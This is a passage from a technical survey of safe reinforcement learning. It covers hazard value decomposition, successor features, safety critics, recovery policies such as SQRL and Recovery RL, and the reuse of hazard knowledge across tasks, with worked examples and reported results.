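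Suppose an agent chooses between actions $a$ and $b$, with no discounting. Action $b$ ends the episode with a task reward of 0.5. Action $a$ leads to a second state, where going left gives +1 for the task and −2 for the hazard, and going right gives 0 for both. Either move ends the episode.

After $a$, the agent's best move is right, so $a$ is worth 0. But separate Q-learning gives $a$ a task value of 1, from going left, and a hazard value of 0, from going right. The sum is 1, so the agent chooses $a$ over $b$. In the second state it adds up the immediate rewards correctly, sees that left is worth −1, and goes right. It ends with 0 instead of 0.5. With Sarsa, both parts learn from the move to the right, so $a$ is worth 0 and the agent chooses $b$ once its random moves have died out.

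In this case the agent loses reward but is not harmed. If the hazard on the left were −0.8 instead of −2, separate Q-learning would still value $a$ at 1, but left would be worth 0.2 in the second state. The agent would then go left and suffer the damage, although $b$ would have given it more reward and no damage.

The problem is worse if the agent can also wait in the second state. Waiting has a task value of about 1, because the agent could still go left later, and a hazard value of 0, because it could still go right instead. Waiting therefore looks better than either move at every step, so the agent waits forever.

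*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) calls such a state an attractor and reports one in a simplified version of Ms. Pac-Man. The player earns 1 for each fruit and loses 10 when one of two ghosts touches it. Each possible fruit position had its own value function. When each function was calculated as if all later actions would be the best ones for that function alone, with a discount factor of 0.9, the player went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. It avoided the ghosts perfectly but neglected the fruit. Lowering the discount factor to 0.4 fixed this, since distant fruit then counted for little, but made the player sensitive to noise in the rewards. When every function was instead calculated as if the player would follow the joint policy, play was close to optimal at 0.9 and tolerated much more noise.

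Van Molle and colleagues build on Q-learning but do not specify which next action each of their two updates assumes. The choice should hardly matter on their grid. A crash ends the episode, so the agent can never gain reward by crashing, and the best actions for the task already avoid obstacles. The same is true of the cliff. The best action differs between the two parts only where the agent can gain by accepting some harm, which it cannot do in either example.

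A sum of separately learned values can still be a useful rough guide. *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) treats the sum as an approximation that takes little computation and has worked well in experiments, and adds a learned correction.

### Correct sums and reusable parts

The sum is correct when each part learns on-policy, meaning that it learns the values of the policy the agent actually follows. Laroche and colleagues proved that the combined agent reaches the best overall policy if every part assumes the joint policy and sees the full state. In an earlier draft, they also showed that if each part updates towards the action with the highest total, the result is the same as ordinary Q-learning on the whole reward.

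But this makes the hazard values harder to reuse. Suppose the agent in the example has learned on-policy that $a$ has a hazard value of 0, because it always goes right afterwards. In a new task, going left gives +5 and $b$ gives 4. The agent will now go left after $a$, for a total of 3 including the hazard, so $b$ is the better choice. If the agent keeps the old hazard value and learns only the task part, it values $a$ at 5, chooses it, and runs into the hazard every time.

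The agent could keep updating its hazard values, but it would have to encounter the hazard again to correct them. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) state the same limit for their own method, which learns a separate value for each part of the reward. These values hold for the current policy and do not predict what will happen once the agent has adapted to different weights on those parts.

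Another option is to have every part assume that the agent will move at random. The parts then share a policy that does not depend on the task, so the hazard values stay valid when the task changes, and the sum of the parts' values is correct for that policy. But an agent that expects to move at random will be far too cautious. Laroche and colleagues point out that it would not cross a bridge, because a random walker would probably fall off. In their maze, it rarely collected all the fruit.

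### What counts as a hazard?

So far we have assumed that the reward is already divided between environment and task, but someone has to divide it. Van Molle and colleagues' rule for the cliff, that negative rewards belong to the environment and positive ones to the task, is only a rough guide. Under this rule, the cliff robot's original penalty of −1 per step goes into the survival function. Reaching the goal stops the penalties, so the survival function encodes the goal's location and will still favour the old location after someone moves the goal. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a robot that wanders safely forever would collect a discounted total of −100, the same as if it fell off the cliff at once.

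Some things are hazards in one task and goals in another. A courier robot should stay away from fire, but a firefighting robot has to approach it. If the firefighting robot reuses the courier's survival function, its exploration filter will rule out the moves it most needs to learn.

One answer is to store predictions about what will happen and leave the judgement of good and bad to the task. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, describe each step by a list of features $\phi$, such as reaching a fire or delivering a parcel, and write the reward as these features multiplied by a list of weights $w$. The successor features $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ are the discounted totals of each feature that the agent can expect under policy $\pi$, so

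$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w$$

Suppose an action leads to 0.2 expected fires and 0.9 expected deliveries. A courier that weights fires at −10 and deliveries at 5 values the action at 2.5. A firefighter that weights fires at 10 and deliveries at 0 values it at 2. Both use the same prediction with different weights. Barreto and colleagues compare this to an animal whose desire for food and water changes with its hunger and thirst.

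To handle a new task, the agent evaluates all its old policies with the new weights, and in each state takes the action with the highest value under any of them. Barreto and colleagues proved that the resulting policy is at least as good as the best old policy, apart from a term that depends on the error in the estimates. But the guarantee concerns total reward, so a large enough gain in the task can still outweigh harm.

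Successor features also depend on the policy, so the courier's expected number of fires is low partly because the courier avoids them. Lehnert, Tellex and Littman (2017), in *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much this matters on a 10-by-10 grid. They moved the goal from corner to corner and let the agent explore widely again after each move. Episodes took 34.5 steps on average with successor features, compared with 99.5 for an ordinary learner. But when they fixed exploration at 30 percent random moves, the agent learned the first goal and then ran out of time on the others. They concluded that stored features can start the search for a new policy, but the agent still has to adjust them. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) is more positive about the wider field, finding across separate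 experiments that knowledge acquired without the task reward can reduce how much the agent has to learn later, and sometimes make later learning unnecessary.

Van Molle and colleagues describe earlier work in which Konidaris and Barto separated a "problem-space", which can differ for each task, from an "agent-space", which stays the same across tasks. Their agent used the agent-space to predict the value of states it had not seen before. For example, a robot's sensor reading that shows a drop ahead means the same thing in any building, while its map coordinates are useful in only one, so a survival function that uses the sensor is more likely to work in a new place.

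Designers can also label failures separately and ignore the sign of the reward. For the two robots above, the label could be overheating, which both should avoid. The firefighter can still approach a fire as long as it stays cool enough. *SLAC* (Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín, 2025) uses labels of this kind for a real two-armed robot on a mobile base. Its safety reward penalises large or abrupt movements, collisions and excessive force, and is the same for every task. The robot first learned general skills in a crude simulator, with this safety reward and no task reward. It then learned four tasks in the real world, such as wiping a whiteboard and sweeping rubbish into a bag, by choosing among those skills. During training it broke the safety constraints 5 times in total, compared with 45 for a method that learned from scratch and 130 for one that started from simulated data on the task itself.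 The experiment compares whole systems, so it does not show how much the safety reward contributed.

In the simulator, Hu and colleagues added the safety values to the other values but evaluated all of them under one policy, as the proof requires. The robot afterwards reuses the skills, and a skill that already avoids collisions does not need a separate hazard value.

### A veto instead of a sum

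When reward and danger are added together, a large enough reward can outweigh any danger, as it could with the crash penalty in the delivery example. The penalty for danger can also outweigh the reward for the task. MacGlashan and colleagues studied a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward and a penalty for falling. An untrained agent falls far more often than it walks, so early in training the agent tended to stand still. They fixed this by starting the weight on falls at 0.01 and raising it to 1 during training. Falls in a simulator do no damage, but on a real robot this schedule would remove most of the protection when the robot falls most often.

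The alternative is to use the hazard part as a veto. The agent discards every action whose hazard value is below some threshold, then picks the remaining action with the highest task value. In the example with $a$ and $b$, suppose the threshold is 0 and the hazard part assumes the most cautious future. Going left has a hazard value of −2, so the veto removes it. The task part must also leave out forbidden actions when it looks ahead. It then values $a$ at 0, so the agent correctly chooses $b$.

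The veto works here under the same assumption that made the sum fail. A hazard value that assumes the agent will act as cautiously as possible afterward shows whether the agent can still stay safe after an action, and this does not depend on the task. If going left earns a reward of 5 in a new task, the stored hazard values are still correct and the veto still forbids going left. It would forbid going left even for a reward of 1,000, which is right if the hazard is a fall that destroys the robot but too strict if it is a scratch on the robot's paint.

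A veto makes the choice of labels more important. If hazard and reward are added together, a firefighter with the courier's hazard values might still approach a fire for a high enough reward, but under a veto it never would. Small risks can also add up. If the threshold allows a 1 percent chance of failure and the agent takes a hundred actions at that limit, it has about a 63 percent chance of failing at least once, even though it could have acted more cautiously at any point. Safety critics serve as vetoes, and later work, including *Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), tests whether an agent can apply its knowledge of hazards to new tasks.

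## How does a separate estimate of risk keep the learner out of trouble?

To veto dangerous actions, the agent needs an estimate of danger that it can check before every action, and an alternative for when the estimate is too high. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed both for industrial plants. Their safety function estimates the worst that will happen if the agent takes a given action and then follows a backup policy, which leads the plant back to states the agent already knows to be safe.

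### A turbine past saving

Hans and colleagues tested the idea on a simplified simulation of a gas turbine. More fuel gives more power, but at high output the combustion chamber hums, and heavy humming damages the turbine. Fuel $f$ lies between 0 and 1 and changes by at most 0.05 per step. Humming $h$ follows the rule

$$h_{t+1} = \max\left(2f_{t+1}h_t,\ f_{t+1}/5\right),$$

so strong humming keeps growing while fuel is above one half. The reward goes up with fuel and down with humming, and any reward below −1 counts as damage.

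Suppose fuel is at 0.95 and humming is at 3. The reward is about 3.3, close to the highest possible value of 3.6. But no policy can now prevent the damage. Even if the controller cuts the fuel at every step, humming rises to 5.4, then 9.2, then 14.7, and the third reward is about −5.9.

A sum of future rewards is a poor guide to such states, because several good rewards can make up for a fatal one. To learn a backup policy, Hans and colleagues therefore replaced the sum with the worst single reward to come:

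$$Q_{\min}(s,a) = \min_{s'} \min\left[r,\ \max_{a'} Q_{\min}(s',a')\right]$$

Here $s'$ ranges over every possible next state, and $r$ is the reward for moving to it. In the example, this value is far below −1 even though the current reward is excellent.

In one experiment, the backup policy was a hand-written controller that raised the fuel when it was at 0.4 or below and lowered it otherwise. In another, the agent learned the backup policy from 324 steps of a teacher's control. Neither experiment caused any damage, and both gathered enough data for a learner to find the optimal policy. The second explored a smaller area because its backup policy was weaker and the safety function ruled out actions earlier than necessary. Any estimate of risk depends on what the agent will do next, and later researchers have disagreed about what future behavior to assume.

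### Correcting an action one step ahead

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, worked on systems such as data-centre cooling, where an action is a set of continuous quantities and a filter cannot go through the options one by one. Their safety layer keeps a measured quantity $c(s)$, such as temperature, below a limit $C$. A neural network learns from logged data how strongly each part of the action affects that quantity, which gives the prediction

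$$c(s') \approx c(s) + g(s)^\top a.$$

The layer then replaces the proposed action $a$ with the closest action whose predicted result is within the limit. If no more than one limit matters at a time, the answer takes a few lines of code:

$$a^* = a - \lambda\, g(s), \qquad \lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{c(s) + g(s)^\top a - C}{g(s)^\top g(s)}\right)$$

Suppose a server room is at 24 degrees and the limit is 25. One unit of extra computing load adds 2 degrees and one unit of extra cooling removes 1, so $g = (2, -1)$. The agent proposes 1 unit of load and 0.5 units of cooling, which would bring the room to 25.5 degrees. The excess is 0.5 and $g^\top g$ is 5, so $\lambda = 0.5/5 = 0.1$. The layer changes the action to 0.8 units of load and 0.6 units of cooling, which brings the predicted temperature to exactly 25.

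For each of their simulated tasks, Dalal and colleagues trained the network on 1,000 episodes of random actions, which ended early if the agent broke a limit. With the layer, the agent then broke no limits while learning the task, and it learned faster than without it.

The layer checks only one step ahead. In the turbine example, a one-step check would allow the first two cuts in fuel but find no acceptable action at the third. Dalal and colleagues restrict their method to physical systems where a correction over one or a few steps is enough, and they set the limits with some slack to allow for inertia.

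### The safety critic

To detect trouble further off, the agent can learn the probability that an action leads to failure at any later time. Let $I(s)$ be 1 if state $s$ is a failure and 0 otherwise, and suppose that a failure ends the episode. If the agent has already failed, the probability is 1. If it hasn't, the probability is the average of what it will be one step later, when the agent is in state $s'$ and its policy picks action $a'$:

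$$F(s,a) = I(s) + (1 - I(s))\,\mathbb{E}[F(s',a')]$$

The factor $1 - I(s)$ stops the count at the first failure, so $F$ can't exceed 1. Safety critics usually add a discount factor $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = I(s) + (1 - I(s))\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}[Q_{\text{risk}}(s',a')]$$

With discounting, a failure $k$ steps ahead counts as $\gamma_{\text{risk}}^k$ instead of 1. The agent learns the critic much as it learns any Q-function. One failure raises the risk estimate for the action just before it, and later updates raise the estimates for the actions that led up to it. Apart from its sign, the critic is close to the survival function of Van Molle and colleagues, but the agent compares the critic's estimate with a threshold instead of adding it to the task values.

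The threshold looks like a limit on the probability of failure, but discounting changes its meaning. Suppose an agent has a 1 percent chance of failing at every step, whatever it does, and the discount factor is 0.9. The critic's value is then the same at every step:

$$Q = 0.9\,(0.01 + 0.99\,Q), \qquad \text{so} \quad Q = \frac{0.009}{0.109} \approx 0.083$$

With a threshold of 0.1, the agent may take a step that has a 1 percent risk of failure. But if it takes that risk at each of 100 steps, its chance of failing at least once is 63 percent.

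Discounting can keep small, steady risks below the threshold, but it does less harm when the danger is sudden and predictable. A certain collision exceeds the threshold once it is 21 steps away or closer, which usually leaves enough time to turn.

Removing the discount causes a different problem. In the example, an agent that runs for long enough will almost certainly fail, so the undiscounted critic would give every action a value of 1. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) plotted critics for several simulated rooms. They found that when the discount factor was too high, the estimated danger spread so far from the obstacles that it was hard to tell safe places from unsafe ones.

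### Learning to be safe before learning the task

In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) built a method called SQRL around such a critic. Failures are tolerable in its pre-training phase but not in its fine-tuning phase. For example, a simulated four-legged robot first learns to walk at 0.3 metres per second, then has to learn to walk at 0.4 without falling.

In pre-training, the robot learns a policy and a critic at the same time. The policy learns from all the robot's experience, using soft actor-critic, an algorithm that also rewards varied actions. The critic learns only from recent episodes in which the robot avoided actions above the risk threshold. If it also learned from the robot's first, nearly random attempts, where careful steps were followed by flailing and falls, it would rate the careful steps as dangerous. In the episodes used to train the critic,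 the robot prefers actions whose estimated risk is just below the threshold, since they reveal most about where the boundary lies.

SQRL applies the threshold $\epsilon$ by masking, which means setting the probability of every risky action to zero:

$$\bar\pi(a \mid s) \propto \begin{cases} \pi(a \mid s) & \text{if } Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) \le \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The robot draws a batch of candidate actions from its policy, discards the risky ones and picks from the rest according to the policy's probabilities. If all of them are too risky, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. Srinivasan and colleagues observed that these fallback actions typically steadied the robot but limited its reward for the rest of the episode.

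In fine-tuning, the robot keeps its policy and critic, receives the reward for the faster walk, and masks every action from the start. A Lagrange multiplier adds a penalty when the policy's own proposals are too risky, so the policy gradually depends less on the mask.

Srinivasan and colleagues proved that the discounted probability of failure stays below $\epsilon$ throughout fine-tuning, given four assumptions:

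- The critic gives the true discounted failure probability for every state and action in the robot's experience.
- If an action can lead directly to a failure, it does so with a probability greater than $\epsilon$.
- The pre-training data cover all the states and actions that come up in fine-tuning.
- In every safe state, some action can lead to another safe state.

These are strong conditions, and Srinivasan and colleagues say that their experiments do not assume them. The agent with a 1 percent risk at every step violates the second condition, which, with a threshold of 0.1, requires every action to carry either no immediate risk or a risk above 10 percent. The third is doubtful for almost any new task. For example, a robot that walks faster will get into postures it never had at the lower speed. The turbine violates the fourth, because just before the damage every available action is fatal.

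The experiments used a discount factor of 0.7 and a threshold of 0.1 by default. At these settings, a perfect critic would allow a constant 4.7 percent risk of failure per step, which means a more than 90 percent chance of failing within 50 steps.

All the experiments were in simulation. In the first, an agent with unsteady steps had to reach a goal by crossing a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by taking a longer way round. Every method learned to reach the goal, but only SQRL was safe while learning, falling in about 1 percent of cases. Lowering the threshold made the agent more cautious. At 0.05 it walked round the pits, and at 0.2 it took the bridge.

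With a critic, the four-legged robot fell about 5 percent of the time while learning the faster walk, about a third of the rate for the same algorithm without one. In the last experiment, a five-fingered hand had to turn a cube further than it had in pre-training. The hand dropped the cube least often with SQRL, but it became better at the task without a critic, because the critic had made it overcautious. These figures exclude failures during pre-training.

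### A second policy that takes over

SQRL can choose only among actions that its policy suggests. If the policy strongly favours the edge of a cliff, every candidate in the batch may be dangerous. Thananjeyan and colleagues gave the agent a second policy for such moments, the recovery policy, whose only aim is to bring the critic's estimate down:

$$a = \begin{cases} a_{\text{task}} & \text{if } Q_{\text{risk}}(s, a_{\text{task}}) \le \epsilon \\ a_{\text{rec}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

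The task policy pursues the reward and has no safety term at all. Any standard algorithm can train it.

The critic and the recovery policy first learn from recorded accidents. For the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues placed the agent at random points and steered it into the nearest obstacle. Of the 10,000 recorded steps for one maze, 1,163 ended in a violation. The recordings don't have to show how to do the task, so accidents from other tasks in the same place would also work. Both then keep learning while the agent practises.

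The takeover rule can cause the task policy to keep proposing the same unsafe action. Suppose a robot proposes to drive forward into a wall, and the recovery policy backs it away instead. If the robot records only that it backed up and got no closer to the goal, it learns nothing about driving forward. Its estimated value for driving forward stays as high as before, so it proposes that action again and the recovery policy has to intervene again.

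Thananjeyan and colleagues solve this by relabelling. To train the task policy, the robot records the action the policy proposed together with the result of the action the robot took. The policy then learns that proposing to drive forward at this wall moves the robot backwards and earns nothing, so it tries something else. The recovery policy in effect becomes part of the task policy's environment, like a spring that pushes the robot off the wall. Alshiekh and colleagues had allowed the same relabelling for their shields. In Recovery RL, the robot rarely completed its task without it.

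### What Recovery RL achieved

Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with an unconstrained learner and five safe learning methods, including SQRL, on six simulated tasks. Four were navigation tasks, one of which used camera images. In the other two, a gripper had to lift a red block from among others without toppling any, and in one of these it also had to avoid a moving arm. They scored each method by dividing its successes by its violations, after adding 1 to each to avoid dividing by zero. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method's.

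On the red-block task without the moving arm, Recovery RL had both the most successes and the fewest violations. With the moving arm, some other methods succeeded more often. On both red-block tasks, one version of the recovery policy used a world model, a learned predictor of what happens next, to try out sequences of actions and choose the least risky. It did much better than a version that learned directly which action lowers the risk. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning makes up for some of the critic's errors.

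The physical test used a surgical research robot with delicate, cable-driven arms. The robot had to reach a target without touching red obstacles, using only images from an overhead camera. Recovery RL's ratio was 3 times that of the next best method, but the test compared it with only two other methods and ran each method only three times.

The ratio counts only the violations during task training. The recordings for the surgical robot contained another 649 steps in violation, which people had caused deliberately and under control. Such violations are acceptable when the obstacle is soft plastic, but they would not be if the hazard were a cliff.

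Thananjeyan and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time on the red-block task. Performance fell sharply without the recorded accidents, but much less when the critic and the recovery policy stopped learning after pre-training. Cutting the number of recorded steps from 20,000 to 1,000 reduced performance only a little, but cutting it further reduced performance more. Most of the protection therefore came from what the agent learned before it started the task.

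The remaining violations had two causes. In the maze, about 85 percent occurred while the recovery policy was already in control, as did more than 95 percent in the red-block task without the moving arm. In these cases the critic had detected the danger, but either it did so too late or the recovery policy failed to prevent the violation. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging, because the robot could call a human supervisor instead of relying on the recovery policy. That would help only if the critic detected the danger early enough for a person to react. On the surgical robot, none of the violations occurred under the recovery policy, because the critic, which worked from images, missed the danger every time.

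### Whose future should the critic predict?

The critic's equation includes the agent's next action, $a'$, so the designer must choose which policy supplies it. Suppose an action leads onto a narrow ledge, where the half-trained task policy would fall 40 percent of the time and a good recovery policy would fall 1 percent of the time. A risk threshold of 10 percent would rule out the action if the critic assumes the task policy will act next, but allow it if the critic assumes the recovery policy will.

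Srinivasan and colleagues' theory uses the masked policy, which the robot follows, but their code takes the critic's next action from the unmasked policy. Early in training, the critic rated most actions as dangerous, so the mask rejected many good ones.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that the critic should predict what happens under the recovery policy rather than the task policy. They compare a critic that predicts the task policy's future to a beginner who has driven off several narrow roads and concludes that narrow roads are very dangerous, even though the beginner could practise on them with an expert ready to take the wheel. They think Recovery RL has the same problem, and that the agent should have to avoid only dead ends, which are states from which no policy can escape failure. They proved that in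 an environment without randomness, a critic for the best possible recovery policy can identify exactly these states if failure follows within a known number of steps and the threshold is set to match.

They compared their version with Recovery RL on five simulated navigation tasks, and their version had fewer violations during training on four of them. With a simulated car, their version had 786 violations and ended with an average reward of 15.4, while Recovery RL had 1,006 violations and ended with 1.8. An unconstrained learner reached 16.7 but had 14,850 violations. On the fifth task, with a four-legged robot, their version had more violations than Recovery RL (706 against 546) and earned the same reward.

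The change of critic may not account for all of this, since Zhang and colleagues also changed how the critic learns from recorded data and stopped updating it during the task. The recorded data covered two million steps, half from an unconstrained learner and half from random actions, so a great many failures had happened before the count began.

If the critic's risk estimates assume that a backup policy will take over, that policy has to work. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles*, Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues (2024) therefore train the backup policy first, by having a robot arm practise evasive movements from arbitrary starting states. The arm learns other tasks only after this training. The backup policy then both estimates the risk of a collision and supplies the alternative action. A poor backup policy makes the agent overly cautious,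 as it did with the turbine. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that hand-designed backup controllers often produce a needlessly small safe region, and trains an extra backup policy to enlarge it.

*Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yuan and Ren, 2023) compared three measures of risk for deciding when a recovery policy should take over from the learner. In the experiment, a simulated robot had to drive to a target among obstacles. The best measure was a critic that predicted what would happen to a robot moving at random. The distance to the nearest obstacle came second, and a critic for the recovery policy itself came last.

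Their maps of the critics suggest why. The random robot's estimated risk fell evenly with distance from an obstacle, because a robot moving at random is more likely to hit things nearby. The recovery policy's critic showed no such regular pattern. But a critic that estimates risk for random moves will overestimate the danger wherever staying safe takes skill, as with Laroche and colleagues' agent, which would not cross a bridge.

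In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) found a further problem with critics that learn from cautious behaviour. Their robot arm had to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling any. A safety policy that practises only avoiding spills may never grasp the bag, so its critic has hardly any data on lifting or dragging it, the actions it must evaluate during the task. With a critic trained this way, the robot moved erratically and spilled sweets in 20 percent of trials. Taking half the training data from the task policy reduced the spills.

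These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the policy whose future the critic predicts need not be the one that supplies its training data. When a veto hands control to a recovery policy, the critic should in principle predict the future under that policy, since the veto should depend only on whether the agent can still escape. To learn that prediction, the critic needs data on the actions a task policy might propose. Zhang and colleagues got such data from their unconstrained learner and from random actions. Wang and colleagues' random explorer also supplied varied data, and their experiment cannot separate the benefit of that variety from the effect of predicting the future under random actions.

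### Taking over or nudging

Wang and colleagues found a weakness in the takeover rule when an obstacle stood between the robot and its target. The task policy drove the robot towards the obstacle and the recovery policy drove it back, so it moved back and forth at the edge of the danger zone, sometimes even after both policies had finished learning. They added a reward for acting as the recovery policy would in risky places. When they later switched the recovery policy off, the robot's average cost was between 4 and 6, compared with 8 without the extra reward and 16 for an unconstrained learner. Its reward was slightly lower than without the addition. The extra reward was not enough to keep training safe when used alone from the start.

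Nakamura and colleagues replaced the takeover with something closer to Dalal and colleagues' safety layer. Their filter samples thousands of actions and, from those the critic accepts, picks the one most similar to the proposed action. The critic's values have to change smoothly for this to work, or it will give nearly the same value to every action until the last moment.

They tried both rules with the same critic on the bag of sweets, in 60 trials each. Without a filter, the robot spilled the sweets in 62 percent of trials and picked up the bag safely in the other 38 percent. Both rules prevented every spill. Under the takeover rule, the robot stalled in 62 percent of trials, so it succeeded no more often than before. Under the rule that substitutes the closest acceptable action, it succeeded in 80 percent. The task policy was already trained, so the experiment does not show how the choice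 of rule affects a robot that is still learning.

### Taking over when the critic is unsure

The surgical robot's critic estimated low risk just before collisions. A critic may give a low estimate because many similar actions turned out well or because it has hardly any data. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) presents a critic that distinguishes these cases by estimating both the risk and its epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from lack of data.

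The critic treats each risk value as a draw from a bell curve whose mean and spread are unknown, and outputs four numbers that describe its knowledge of that curve. The first is the best guess for the mean, which the critic converts to a probability. The others are $\nu$, the strength of the evidence for that guess, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which describe the likely spread. The epistemic uncertainty is

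$$\sigma^2_{\text{epi}} = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha - 1)}.$$

Suppose two actions both have an estimated risk of 0.2, with $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 1$. If $\nu$ is 10 for the first and 0.5 for the second, their uncertainties are 0.05 and 1. Training penalises the critic for assigning strong evidence to an estimate that is far off. Shithil and Liu trained the critic on 10, 50 and 100 percent of their data about one kind of failure, and the uncertainty fell with each increase.

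The recovery policy takes over if either the risk or the uncertainty exceeds its threshold. For a robot that plugs in a USB connector, the thresholds were 0.65 for risk and 0.45 for uncertainty, so the robot could carry out the first action in the example but not the second. The recovery policy learned beforehand from people who steered the robot out of near-failures by remote control, and it did not change afterwards. For the USB task, they did this 200 times.

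Shithil and Liu tested the method on two simulated tasks (pulling the middle block from a stack and fitting a nut onto a peg) and on the USB task with a real robot arm. The table gives the average number of unsafe events per training run, with the final policy's success rate in brackets. The older critic estimates risk in the style of SQRL. All three versions with a takeover used the same recovery policy.

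| Takeover rule | Block | Nut | USB connector |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 270 (67%) | 450 (52%) | 56 (71%) |
| Older critic, risk only | 220 (75%) | 358 (61%) | 35 (68%) |
| New critic, risk only | 234 (77%) | 360 (63%) | 32 (66%) |
| New critic, risk or uncertainty | 154 (81%) | 310 (67%) | 15 (83%) |

Compared with the older critic, the full method reduced unsafe events by 30 percent for the block, 13 percent for the nut and 57 percent for the USB connector. The third row shows that the gain came from the second trigger, because the robot did no better with the new critic's risk estimate alone than with the older critic. Despite the extra caution, the full method had the highest success rate on all three tasks, and the recovery policy took over less often as the task policy improved.

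A common way to measure this kind of uncertainty is to train several critics and see how much they disagree. On the real robot, this method took about 8 milliseconds per decision, compared with 2.6 for the new critic, which also detected unsafe runs more reliably. The new critic still missed 18 percent of unsafe runs on the USB task, and more when the scene differed from its training data.

The USB results come from three training sessions of three hours each. Fifteen unsafe events per session is one every 12 minutes. A laboratory can accept that rate when the worst outcome is a bent connector. Shithil and Liu say their method does not guarantee zero violations, since both the critic and the recovery policy learn from limited data.

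## Can knowledge of hazards be reused for a new task?

Training a safety critic takes accidents, so it is better to train it once and reuse it for many tasks. Van Molle and colleagues' agent kept its survival function for a second task on a small grid. Later researchers have tried reuse in harder settings, with the same kind of hazards and a new goal. Their methods differ in what the agent keeps: a detector of dangerous states, a prior that rules out certain actions, a representation of how near failure is, or a whole policy for staying safe.

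### A detector of dangerous states

Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta (2024), in *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments*, trained a standard classifier to detect dangerous states on a 10-by-10 grid where the agent had to get past an obstacle that moved up and down. The agent first practised for 4,000 episodes, making 60 percent of its moves at random. Whenever it hit the obstacle, the states up to two steps before the collision counted as dangerous. The classifier then learned to recognise these states from the agent's direction, the obstacle's direction and the distance between them, and was right 92 percent of the time.

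The agent then learned to reach a goal on each of three new 15-by-15 grids. Whenever the detector signaled danger, a hand-written rule took over and made the agent wait or step out of the obstacle's path. The table shows the share of training episodes that ended in a collision.

| New grid | Q-learning | Q-learning with detector | Sarsa | Sarsa with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.7% | 6.2% | 17.0% | 1.1% |
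| 2 | 14.8% | 3.2% | 10.1% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 12.9% | 4.8% | 9.2% | 2.7% |

With the detector, the agent also reached the goal more often in all six comparisons. But the comparisons involved only one kind of hazard, so a single small grid could provide all the experience needed. Some of the improvement may also be due to the hand-written rule, which could use a "do nothing" action that the ordinary agent lacked. Entezami and colleagues acknowledge that a reliable rule of this kind can be hard to write for other environments.

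### Actions that were bad in every earlier task

The detector depends on someone defining a collision as harm. Karimpanal, Rana and colleagues do without this definition in *Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent compares the Q-functions of several tasks it has already learned. An action that was bad in all of these tasks is probably dangerous, whereas one that was bad in only one probably just led away from that task's goal.

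For each earlier task $i$, the agent scores how much worse an action is than the best one available:

$$w_i(s,a) = \left|\frac{Q_i(s,a) - \max_{a'} Q_i(s,a')}{\max_{a'} Q_i(s,a')}\right|$$

It then multiplies the average score by a number between 0 and 1 that measures how evenly the badness is spread over the tasks. If the product exceeds a threshold, the action counts as undesirable.

When the cliff robot is five moves from its goal, its best action is worth 9.6 and stepping over the edge is worth −100, so that step scores 11.4. The score is about the same when the goal is in the top left corner, so the average is high and the scores are even across the two tasks. Moving left scores only 0.02 in the first task and 0 in the second. If entering a fire scores 11 for the courier and 0 for the firefighter, the evenness is close to 0, and the action does not count as undesirable.

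From the old Q-functions, the agent works out what reward each undesirable action must have brought, and it learns a new Q-function from these rewards alone. This is the prior. In a new task, if an exploratory move has a below-average value under the prior, the agent rejects it with probability $\rho$ and picks another. Karimpanal and colleagues showed that the chance of an unsafe exploratory move, as a fraction of the chance under epsilon-greedy exploration, is then

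$$1 - \frac{\rho(|A|\,C - U)}{|A| - U},$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $U$ is the number of unsafe ones, and $C$ is the share of unsafe actions that the prior catches. They set $\rho$ to 0.95. With four actions, one of them unsafe, and a prior that catches 90 percent, the fraction is 0.18. For the cliff robot, the chance of a random step over the edge would fall from 2.5 percent to about 0.4 percent. Even a perfect prior would leave 0.125 percent, because the agent ignores the prior on 5 percent of exploratory moves so that it can still try everything.

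After learning four goals on a 21-by-24 grid, an agent with the prior hit fewer obstacles on the way to a fifth goal than the same learner without it. In a Safety Gym room with 12 hazards, a prior from three earlier tasks reduced collisions and raised the reward. A Lagrangian method was much safer there but earned little reward, and it had a cost signal, which the agent with the prior lacked.

The quality of the prior depends on how varied the earlier tasks were. If all the earlier goals had been on the right, moving left would have been bad every time, and the prior could mark it as a hazard. The prior is also specific to particular locations. When Karimpanal and colleagues added or removed a few obstacles in the grid, the old prior was a useful starting point for learning a new one. But when they shifted most of the obstacles by two squares, it was slightly worse than starting from nothing.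 A detector that uses the distance to an obstacle should handle such a shift better.

### Steps until failure

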